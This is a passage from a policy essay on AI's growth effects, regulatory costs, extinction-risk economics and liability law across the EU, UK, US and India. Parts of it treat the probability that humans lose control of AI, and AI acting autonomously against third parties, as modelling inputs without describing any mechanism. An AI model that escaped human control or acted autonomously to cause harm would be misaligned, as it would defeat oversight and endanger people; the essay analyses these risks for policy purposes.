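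Acemoglu took his inputs for the United States from earlier studies. About 20 percent of work, measured by its share of the economy, was exposed to AI, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments had found savings of 40 percent on writing tasks and 14 percent among customer support staff, so he used the average, 27 percent. Labour makes up only a little more than half of costs, which reduced the overall saving to 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. He then lowered this to 0.53 percent because the remaining tasks would be harder for AI to learn, and expected GDP to rise by about 1 percent once companies had invested more. The IMF's ceiling of 1.5 points a year would compound to 16 percent over the same period.

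The low result depends on the inputs as well as the formula. The last three rows of the table below use invented inputs to show how much the result changes.

| Tasks exposed | Of these, worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Acemoglu) | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 60% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 9% |

### Has AI progress overtaken the low estimates?

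Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The experiments tested people using early-2020s chatbots for single tasks, and the 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, which companies can adopt only by buying or building special systems. By November 2026, British MPs were describing agents that carry out tasks on their own, and two House chairs in Washington were worried about a free model that could build complete cyberattack tools. More tasks are now exposed, and software that does a whole job saves more than software that helps with part of it. A calculation done today should therefore start well below the first row of the table.

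Later estimates from the same formula are higher. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel took their inputs from other studies and estimated 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's result, spread over ten years, is at the very bottom of that range. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the UK. The UK government converted this into £55 billion to £140 billion of extra output by 2030 in its *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans*. This is a clear improvement on the £47 billion ceiling because it is a range and has a named source.

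Companies with a commercial interest in AI have also used the method. In November 2025 Anthropic applied it to records of how people used its models and estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year for the United States. In January 2026 it cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks the models failed. BCG adapted the OECD's method and got a lower estimate than the OECD, despite having a commercial reason to produce a high one. It acknowledges that its results depend heavily on the assumed gain in each task. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, published on a Microsoft UK site, used the AI model GPT-4 to judge which tasks AI could support and estimated £550 billion of extra GDP by 2035, equal to nearly a fifth of the UK economy today.

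Other objections concern what the formula omits. It counts the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, so it excludes new products and faster scientific discovery. Acemoglu acknowledged the second omission but thought such discoveries unlikely to matter much within ten years, a judgment that has held up less well than his others. The formula also works best for small changes, and automating a large part of research would be a large one. However, work that AI cannot do limits how much it can speed up growth. A drug that a model designs in a week still needs years of trials. Companies also take time to reorganise around a new tool, so better models raise GDP only after a delay.

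The evidence now favours the middle estimates, of roughly half a percentage point to somewhat over one point a year, over Acemoglu's, and it does not rule out much higher growth if AI automates research. This should affect how legislators weigh risk, because large growth and severe danger both depend on very capable systems. A committee that cites the highest forecast but dismisses the loss of human control as speculative is assuming very capable AI in its growth estimate but not in its assessment of risk. Likewise, a legislator who expects AI to be too weak to matter for growth has less reason to fear it.

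### The missing figures for harm

None of the committees included a forecast of harm alongside the growth forecasts. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came closest in 2024, when it defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage. This is a threshold, not an estimate, but it can be used to calculate an expected loss. British officials value preventing one death at about £2 million when they assess road schemes, so 1,000 deaths count as £2 billion. Adding £30 billion of damage and assuming a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe each year gives an expected loss of £320 million a year.

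An expected loss of £320 million a year is less than 1 percent of the government's £47 billion, so putting a price on harm would not automatically help those who want stricter rules. But it would justify spending up to £320 million a year on measures that removed the risk. The expected loss rises quickly for worse events. The British economy shrank by about a tenth in the pandemic year of 2020, and a 1 percent annual chance of a similar loss amounts to an expected loss of about £3 billion a year. Nobody knows the true probability, but the growth forecasts rest on guesses too. A sum of money means little for extinction or a permanent loss of control, and a committee would do better to argue about what probability of these outcomes it is willing to accept.

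Everyday harms are easier to count, and officials sometimes have the numbers. India's home ministry told the Lok Sabha in July 2025 that people had lost 22,845 crore rupees, about $2.7 billion, to cyber fraud in 2024, three times as much as the year before. Nobody has shown what share AI caused, but the communications committee could still have included the total in its recommendations on fraud.

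A better GDP forecast would not fill this gap, because GDP is a poor measure of harm. If a fraudster clones a voice and steals £10,000, the money changes hands and GDP hardly moves. If the victim's bank then buys software to detect cloned voices, GDP can rise. When a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, the refusal does not appear in the figures.

One report to the US Congress treated AI's positive and negative effects equally. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economy and the budget, released its first report on AI in December 2024, three days after the House Task Force published its own. The House Budget Committee (2024), which had commissioned the report, described it as a "qualitative analysis" of negative and positive effects. It gave legislators no headline growth figure to weigh against concerns described only in words.

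## Do AI safety rules reduce growth?

In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws assumed that such rules would greatly reduce American growth. A year later, the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights told its government that protecting rights need not reduce growth. Neither group had measured the effect on growth. Economists have measured some effects of earlier technology laws and have begun to model how much growth a society should give up to avoid an AI catastrophe.

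### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Complying with a safety rule takes staff and money that a company could have used on its product. It can also delay the product and its benefits. The largest loss may come from companies that never start because of the rule, and that loss is the hardest to count.

Researchers have studied these losses most closely for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones then fell by half. In their model of the market, the law reduced app use and the value of apps to consumers by about a third each in the long run.

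Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group of similar apps unaffected by the law, and so probably overestimated how many apps the GDPR removed. For example, if Google had cleared out many poor apps for its own reasons in the same months, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute those removals to the law. The true loss may be much smaller than a third, but the objection does not show that it was zero.

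*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) reviews other research linking the GDPR to a shortage of venture capital in Europe. Much of this literature also finds that the law strengthened the largest technology companies at the expense of small ones, because the largest could afford to comply. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, as did several regulators, but the finding that the GDPR strengthened large companies does little for their reputations.

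### What the AI Act might cost

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems have not started, so every figure for their cost is a forecast. The best-known comes from *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 report by Benjamin Mueller published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller also predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20 percent and that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

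Mueller had used a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and partners for the European Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that he had apparently applied its estimate of 17 percent in extra costs to all spending on AI. The study had assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. The estimate was also meant for companies that did none of the required work already, such as checking that a system is accurate.

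Correcting only the share of high-risk systems would cut the €31 billion estimate to €3.1 billion, or about €620 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives a similar maximum of €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification. The two figures are not independent, because the CEPS study informed both. The EU produces about €18 trillion a year, so €600 million is roughly 0.003 percent of its output.

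The cost for each company is harder to settle. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller counted this expense, while Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had such systems. Either assumption may be right for some companies, since a maker of medical devices will have these procedures and a start-up with five employees probably will not.

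Few companies would bear these costs, so even a small total means a large expense for each. Commission staff estimated that up to 7,425 companies might have to register potentially high-risk systems. If those companies shared €600 million equally, each would pay about €81,000 a year, roughly the cost of one skilled employee. Industry estimates are higher. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry article in The Parliament Magazine that kept using Mueller's total, cites a 2025 estimate by the German AI Association of €300,000 a year in operating costs.

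Compliance costs don't include the products that companies abandon. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Some companies said they avoided high-risk products even when this lost them business. Others said customers hesitated to adopt AI for fear of breaking the law, though one interviewee who reported this said deals were still going through.

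The German AI Association supported the study, and 15 interviews cannot show how often companies give up products. The companies' complaints are still informative because most of them supported the Act's aims and its risk-based approach. They objected to vague definitions, late guidance and duplicated paperwork. The online bank N26 estimated an overlap of about 90 percent between the Act's conformity assessment and the checks it already made under German banking rules. Accepting one set of checks for both purposes would save money without weakening protection.

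### Why Europe lags

According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that Europe was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held technology back. The legal scholar Anu Bradford disputes that explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that American companies rose because of deeper features of the American legal and economic system, which the EU has not managed to copy. These include a large single market, plentiful capital for risky ventures, bankruptcy laws that let founders try again, and openness to skilled immigrants.

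The timing supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so it cannot have created their lead. Mario Draghi did not blame regulation alone in his report either.

Bradford's argument is about why Europe has so few giant technology companies, while Janßen and colleagues studied how many apps developers offered in one market. Both can be right, because a rule can reduce the number of new products without explaining the gap between Europe and America. Repealing the rule would not give Europe capital markets like America's.

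Some rules have helped industry. In the 1990s the EU required mobile networks to use one standard, GSM, and Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson became world leaders by building for it. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could likewise lead companies to innovate. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence that such rules change the direction of innovation and prompt some innovation that would not otherwise happen. Evidence that they make companies more productive overall is more disputed, and hardly anyone has tested the idea on digital rules. The Commission defended the GDPR as a way to encourage innovation, but the European privacy technology industry that lawmakers hoped for did not develop.

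### Trust and legal certainty

The Commission predicted that the AI Act would increase trust in AI and therefore its use, and the Commons business committee later made a similar argument for safeguards in the UK, but neither had measured the effect.

The GDPR offers a rough test of this argument. It made apps less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER. By this argument, people should then have trusted apps more and used them more. Janßen and colleagues instead estimated that use fell because people had fewer apps to choose from. The test is weak because it had no control group, and people may care more about an AI system that refuses them a loan than about an app that collects their data. But it is a reason not to assume that protection increases trust enough to offset its economic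 costs.

The evidence for the benefits of legal certainty is slightly better. Customers in the interviews by Hacker and colleagues hesitated because they did not know what the law would require of them. Clear guidance would remove that uncertainty, whether the rules were strict or lenient. Repeatedly reopening the rules could prolong the hesitation, even if each change made them more lenient.

Companies also have reasons to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which firms build products on a developer's AI. These firms bear costs when the AI misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. In the model, competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. Audits and fines raise that investment further without using public money, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits,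 at taxpayers' expense. A legislature worried about growth could therefore subsidize some safety investment.

Market incentives discourage only the harms that cost AI companies money. If a criminal uses a model to rob a bank that never bought it, the developer and its customers may lose nothing. Buyers will not demand protection for other people, so rules against misuse and catastrophe have to do more than rules about faulty products.

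### An everyday harm in numbers

For everyday harms, a legislature can compare a safety rule's costs and benefits in money. Suppose a developer's software screens 200,000 loan applications a year and wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of them. If each of those 1,000 applicants loses €500 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, together they lose €500,000 a year. A testing requirement that halved the errors would save applicants €250,000 a year.

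The highest CEPS cost estimates, for a developer with no quality management system, are €330,000 for set-up and €71,400 a year for maintenance. If the developer spreads the set-up cost over five years, the total is €137,400 a year. The benefit exceeds this by more than €110,000 a year. Some of that benefit may also count as growth, since a bank that wrongly refuses people loses good customers.

A developer that screens only 20,000 applications faces the same costs but saves applicants only €25,000. With these assumptions, the duty's benefits exceed its costs above about 110,000 applications a year. Simpler paperwork or shared testing tools would lower that threshold. A complete exemption for small developers would save them money but leave their applicants unprotected.

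The calculation also gives every wrong refusal the same weight. If most of the 1,000 people belong to one ethnic group, the refusals may be unlawful discrimination, whatever it costs to prevent them. A legislature can use such calculations to choose the cheapest effective safeguard, but not to decide whose rights are worth protecting.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Extinction does not fit into this kind of calculation, because no amount of money could compensate for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

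In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by a rate *g* for each year that society uses it, and each year of use brings a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, *T*. If it survives, people go on consuming at the level they have reached. Expected utility, meaning average well-being after allowing for the chance of extinction, is then proportional to:

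e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*)

The first part is the probability of survival, and *u*(*c*) is the well-being people get from consumption *c*, which starts at *c*₀. Another year of AI raises consumption by *g* × *c*. Each extra unit adds *u′*(*c*) to well-being, so the gain is *g* × *c* × *u′*(*c*). The cost is a probability *δ* of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. Society should continue as long as the gain is at least as large as the cost, which means:

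*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u′*(*c*))

The quantity *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and each American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, which he regards as generous to AI. If the risk is 1 percent a year, society should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, the limit is 5, which *v* already exceeds, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up".

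The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. With *γ* at 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so *v* reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years. The table gives the results for a risk of 1 percent a year.

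| *γ* | Consumption when society should stop | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

A one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable if *γ* is 1, but only a one-in-25 chance if *γ* is 2. Economists commonly use values of *γ* above 1.

Jones then considers an AI that brings a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and people would live for 100 years on average. The next table gives the largest risk worth taking for three kinds of benefit.

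| *γ* | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and a halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because consumption can only make people so much better off. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The best economic case for accepting a large risk is therefore that medicine could lengthen lives, although most committees cite GDP.

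The results also depend on how much weight a society gives to the future. When *γ* is 3, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk in return for infinite consumption from 2.6 to 0.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27 to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk.

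Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to accept bigger risks. An Indian legislator could reasonably give growth more weight than a British one. But if one country accepted a risk of extinction, people in every country would bear it.

Nobody knows the actual risk, so the model cannot show whether society should go ahead. Under the model, a legislator who puts the risk at 10 percent could justify going ahead at once only by assuming that extra consumption loses its value very slowly or that AI will greatly lengthen lives.

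### Safety research as an investment

Jones left spending on safety out of his analysis, and acknowledged that it might be best to delay AI until the risk could be reduced. An online extension of his work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, calculated how long such a pause should be. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, the results supported a pause in some cases.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety research as an investment. An AI developer divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research, which builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability that humans permanently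 lose control of AI in that time, using an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In one policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same development path as before. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years.

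Gan does not convert risk into lost services, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that a catastrophe ends all services and ignoring those delivered before it. Customers can then expect 25 percent of the full value at full speed, and 92 percent of 87 percent, or 80 percent, under the slower policy. If the risk at full speed were lower and the policy reduced it by the same factor, expected output would be equal under both at a full-speed risk of about 14 percent. Above that level, the policy raises expected output, so it is better even for someone who cares only about output. Below it, the policy reduces expected output over those five years, though it still saves lives.

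The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the developer in this scenario cannot stay within both a limit on monthly risk and a 12-month limit on delay.

Slowing AI development without more safety research does not help either. Models already in use can do harm every month, and each advance to a stronger model is dangerous at any speed, so a slower pace lengthens people's exposure to existing models without making any advance safer. Gan also cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who found that faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous. This is a good objection to a pause in which nobody works on safety, but a weaker one to a rule that requires safety work.

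A safety rule need not delay new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research. Customers lose about two months' services, but no new capability is delayed. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger was smaller. Taking the computing power from capability research instead causes delay, but it can require a smaller sacrifice when that research uses most of a developer's computing power.

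### Which trade-offs hold up

The evidence for a trade-off is strongest for rules that impose high fixed costs on small companies. There is much less evidence that safety rules hold back a whole economy. The AI Act's direct costs would be a tiny share of output, so the rules would have to deter a great deal of investment or adoption to slow growth noticeably, and nobody has shown that they do. The Joint Committee's opposite claim is also unproven.

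For catastrophic risk, a legislature mostly has to choose between faster growth now and a better chance of keeping that growth. The decision depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much safety research can reduce the danger, and even a large growth forecast measures neither.

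## What happened to the question of who pays for harm?

India's communications committee left open the question of who pays for harm, the EU abandoned a bill on it, and the American bills have not become law. One might expect legislators who fear burdening business to favour liability, because it costs a careful company much less than audits and release tests, which cost money whether or not a product ever hurts anyone.

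### How liability prevents harm

Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent harm, since they must pay for the harm they cause. That incentive is strongest when the law places the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

The American judge Learned Hand turned this idea into a formula in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if:

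*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an app advises 10,000 farms on fertiliser. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that an error in the app ruins £500 worth of crops on every farm, or £5 million in total. The expected loss is 2 percent of £5 million, or £100,000 a year. If a test that would catch the error costs £60,000 a year, a developer that skips it is negligent. If it costs £150,000, skipping it is not negligent, and the farmers bear the loss.

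Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm even if it was careful. The developer would still skip the £150,000 test, but it would have to compensate the farmers when the error occurred. It could cover the cost by charging each farm £10 more a year, so the farmers would in effect be buying insurance.

A third kind, product liability, depends on whether the product was defective. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) illustrates all three with a road accident. The victim may have claims against a careless driver, the vehicle's owner and, if the vehicle was defective, its producer.

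| Type of liability | What the victim must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Damage, someone's fault, and a causal link between them | Whoever was at fault |
| Strict | That the risk covered by the rule caused the harm | Usually the owner or operator |
| Product | Damage, a defect, and a causal link between them | Usually the manufacturer |

All three give a company too little incentive to prevent harm when it expects to pay less than the cost of the harm it causes. The table applies this to the fertiliser app and the £60,000 test.

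| Circumstances | Expected payment without the test | Does the test save the developer money? |
|---|---|---|
| Every farmer can prove a claim | £100,000 | Yes |
| Only one farmer in four can prove a claim | £25,000 | No |
| Every farmer can prove a claim, but the developer owns only £1 million | £20,000 | No |

Tracing the harm to the app is difficult because crops also fail through drought and pests, and a farmer cannot see how the app reached its advice. A presumption in the victim's favour or a right to see the developer's records would help. Compulsory insurance would cover the whole loss when a developer is too small to pay, and the insurer could charge less to a developer that ran the test.

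Neither remedy is enough for a loss larger than any company's assets. A catastrophe on the scale the Lords committee defined, with a 1 percent annual chance, has an expected loss of roughly £320 million a year. A developer worth £10 billion can lose at most £10 billion, so it expects to pay at most £100 million a year and has no financial reason to buy a £200 million safeguard. Insurers' capital is limited too, and after human extinction there would be no court to award damages. For the worst dangers, liability can only supplement rules that apply before a developer builds or releases a system.

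### Two growth arguments

Opponents of AI liability laws say the laws deter innovation. A start-up that cannot predict how many people will sue it may drop a product or fail to attract investors, while a large company can afford lawyers. Supporters reply that clear liability makes insurance possible and encourages people to buy AI, because customers know that someone will pay if it fails.

Insurers set prices by how likely a claim is and how large it could be. If nobody knows whether a court would blame a farming app's developer, the shop that sold the app or the farmer who followed its advice, all three may have to insure against the same £5 million loss. A clear rule on who is liable would let one of them buy a single policy.

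The certainty argument does not settle who should pay. A law that exempted developers from all claims would also be clear, but farmers would have to insure themselves or go without the app. A legislature that wants certainty still has to decide who is best placed to prevent the harm.

### India: an obstacle to adoption

India's committee encountered the argument for clear liability but did not pursue it. In its 2026 report to Parliament, it reproduced the agriculture ministry's explanation that few farmers use AI because the equipment is expensive, many rural areas lack fast internet, and farmers distrust advice they cannot understand. The ministry also listed farmers' concerns, including that if a system recommends, say, the wrong dose of fertiliser, "it is unclear who is liable for the resulting crop loss".

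The committee responded that the government had set up a steering committee and was holding workshops. The committee then asked for an update on how the ministry was using AI to overcome "the challenges faced in the agriculture sector". The ministry could satisfy that request by describing new apps, without mentioning liability. The liability question did not get past the first step of the four-step check.

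The committee's habit of asking for updates explains this omission better than the growth argument does. The ministry had described unclear liability as a reason farmers avoid AI, so a committee that cared only about adoption would have wanted an answer. Officials responsible for law and for agriculture had even testified at the same sitting in January 2026.

Hand's reasoning also gives farmers a strong case for protection. A developer can test its advice on many soils before selling it, while a farmer may learn of an error only by losing a crop. The home ministry told the committee that India's data protection law allows fines of up to 250 crore rupees, but those fines are for failing to protect personal data and would not compensate a farmer for a ruined harvest.

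### The UK: contracts that shift the cost

The Joint Committee on Human Rights did examine who should pay, and held an evidence session on the liability and accountability of AI systems, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Its September 2026 report found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These deployers often have less power and money, and are not best placed to spot a risk or prevent harm. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with those who are best placed to do so.

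Suppose a small recruitment agency rents hiring software under a contract that makes the agency pay any claim. If the software discriminates, the agency pays, although only the developer can correct the model. To get a lower price or a safer product in return for accepting this risk, the agency would need to know how the software fails and have another supplier who offered better terms.

The committee's principle does not always make the developer responsible. A developer can test whether a model scores ethnic groups differently, but only a prison knows whether its staff treat a score as advice or as an order. Each should be responsible for the errors it can prevent, which is more precise than making either pay for everything.

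Two months before the committee reported, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, came to a more relaxed conclusion. It found that the law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It expected contracts to settle most disputes within the supply chain. Without a contract, victims can often sue for negligence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce thought careless users and developers of narrow applications were more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than developers of general models.

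The taskforce and the committee largely agree about what happens now. The taskforce considers it normal for the law to let contracts allocate risk, while the committee objects that the stronger party writes the contract. The taskforce's case is stronger for disputes between two large companies than for someone harmed by a deployer's software, who signed no contract with the developer and must prove who was careless. Burges Salmon, another law firm, explains that English courts can relax the proof of causation, for example by asking whether a company "materially contributed" to the damage. A victim must still find the evidence and pay for the case.

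The taskforce wanted to give businesses and users more certainty, which is the growth argument for clear law, but it argued that existing law already provides much of it. The Joint Committee put responsibility first and told the government that its proposals need not reduce growth. It drew its finding on liability mainly from witnesses, some of whom disagreed. One told members that existing law treats AI and older statistical methods the same on liability, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The Commons business committee came closest to accepting that clear liability supports adoption when it listed inadequate liability and redress among the gaps that could undermine trust in AI.

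### The US: from health care to harm to outsiders

In its chapter on health care, the House Task Force of 2024 recommended developing standards for AI liability but left open who should pay. Doctors have good reason to want such standards. If a program suggests a diagnosis, a doctor may fear a lawsuit for either following or ignoring it, and may prefer not to use the program.

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws accepted the argument that special rules deter innovation, but they relied on ordinary liability when they said general laws could deal with harm. Under those laws, victims receive compensation only if they can prove their cases and, as with all liability, only after they have been harmed.

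A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm by itself, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The victim must still prove the rest of the case. Vermont legislators introduced a bill that would set separate liability standards for developers and deployers (Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers*, 2026).

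Members of Congress have turned their attention to harm to third parties, people who neither built the AI nor bought it. In October 2026 Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had opposed the moratorium, presented the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The SAFE AI Act, the draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues reported in December.

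These bills would fill the gap that market incentives leave for outsiders, but under the SAFE AI Act's wording, a developer might not be liable when a model helps a criminal break into a company's network, because the model did what its user intended. A model that breaks in without instructions has clearly taken an unintended action. English law makes a similar distinction, according to Burges Salmon. Developers and deployers are unlikely to pay for misuse by criminals unless the AI was obviously dangerous, but they are likely to pay for harm a system causes autonomously unless nobody could have foreseen it.

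The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict AI rules, wrote a model state bill that goes further. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not need to prove negligence or a defect. The institute compares advanced AI development to blasting or storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The bill would solve much of the problem of proof, but it could not make a developer pay more than it owns.

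### The EU's AI Liability Directive

The European Parliament asked for liability rules before the Commission proposed any. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission's proposal of September 2022 was more modest. It kept national fault-based rules and would have changed how victims prove their cases:

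- A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage.
- If a victim proved the other parts of a claim, the court could presume that the company's fault had caused the damage. The company could then try to prove that it had not.

Suppose hiring software rejects a woman, and she can show that its developer illegally skipped a test for bias. Ordinary rules would also require her to prove that the missing test led to her rejection. Under the directive, the developer would instead have had to show that it did not, for instance because she lacked a required licence. But according to Verfassungsblog's legal analysis *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the directive might not have applied if the software only made a recommendation and a human recruiter decided, although courts could have narrowed this exception.

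The Commission justified the directive largely by its effect on growth. It argued in its impact assessment that legal uncertainty, differences between national laws and a lack of compensation would reduce trust in AI and slow its adoption. It cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could add about 1.2 percent to GDP each year, but that figure does not show how much of the gain depends on liability rules. It also admitted that no court cases yet showed the problem, because most of the systems concerned were not on the market. Its staff used the European market for vacuum cleaners as an example to estimate the economic effect.

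Both growth arguments came up at a parliamentary hearing in January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who had doubted that algorithms could discriminate, thought a new law would harm business. Voss replied that companies already faced 27 national liability laws and that one set of rules might be simpler for them, the journalist Isalia Stieffatre reported. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner similarly argued that customers' trust in European AI "would stimulate demand", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025).

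### Why the directive failed

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP. National governments had shown little interest since 2022, and some diplomats were indifferent, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. However, Poland, which then chaired the Council, wanted to continue. Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and Voss had not published his draft report.

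Competitiveness probably also influenced that choice. The withdrawal was part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules. American influence is possible, according to Verfassungsblog, but the directive's prospects were already poor. Most likely, governments' indifference endangered the directive, and the competitiveness agenda gave the Commission little reason to defend it.

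Parliament's internal market committee then supported the withdrawal, voting 32 to 15 on 20 May 2025 to reject the directive (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). Members argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already imposed enough duties, and they criticised the lack of market data and the Commission's reliance on hypothetical scenarios (Digital Policy Alert). The draft opinion also warned of litigation, burdens on small firms and low use of AI (BABL AI, *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, 2025).

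The criticism of the evidence was fair, but the lack of market data also weakened the committee's own prediction that liability would harm business. The committee later accepted the Omnibus, which reduced companies' duties, without an impact assessment. This was a looser standard than it had applied to the directive, although the Omnibus had a deadline and the directive had none.

The opinion's rapporteur, Złotowski, had earlier proposed exempting "standalone software" and "new innovative software" from the revised Product Liability Directive "in order not to hamper innovation", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2022/0302(COD)*. The directive covers software anyway, so he could accurately cite it as an alternative, though he had wanted it to be much narrower.

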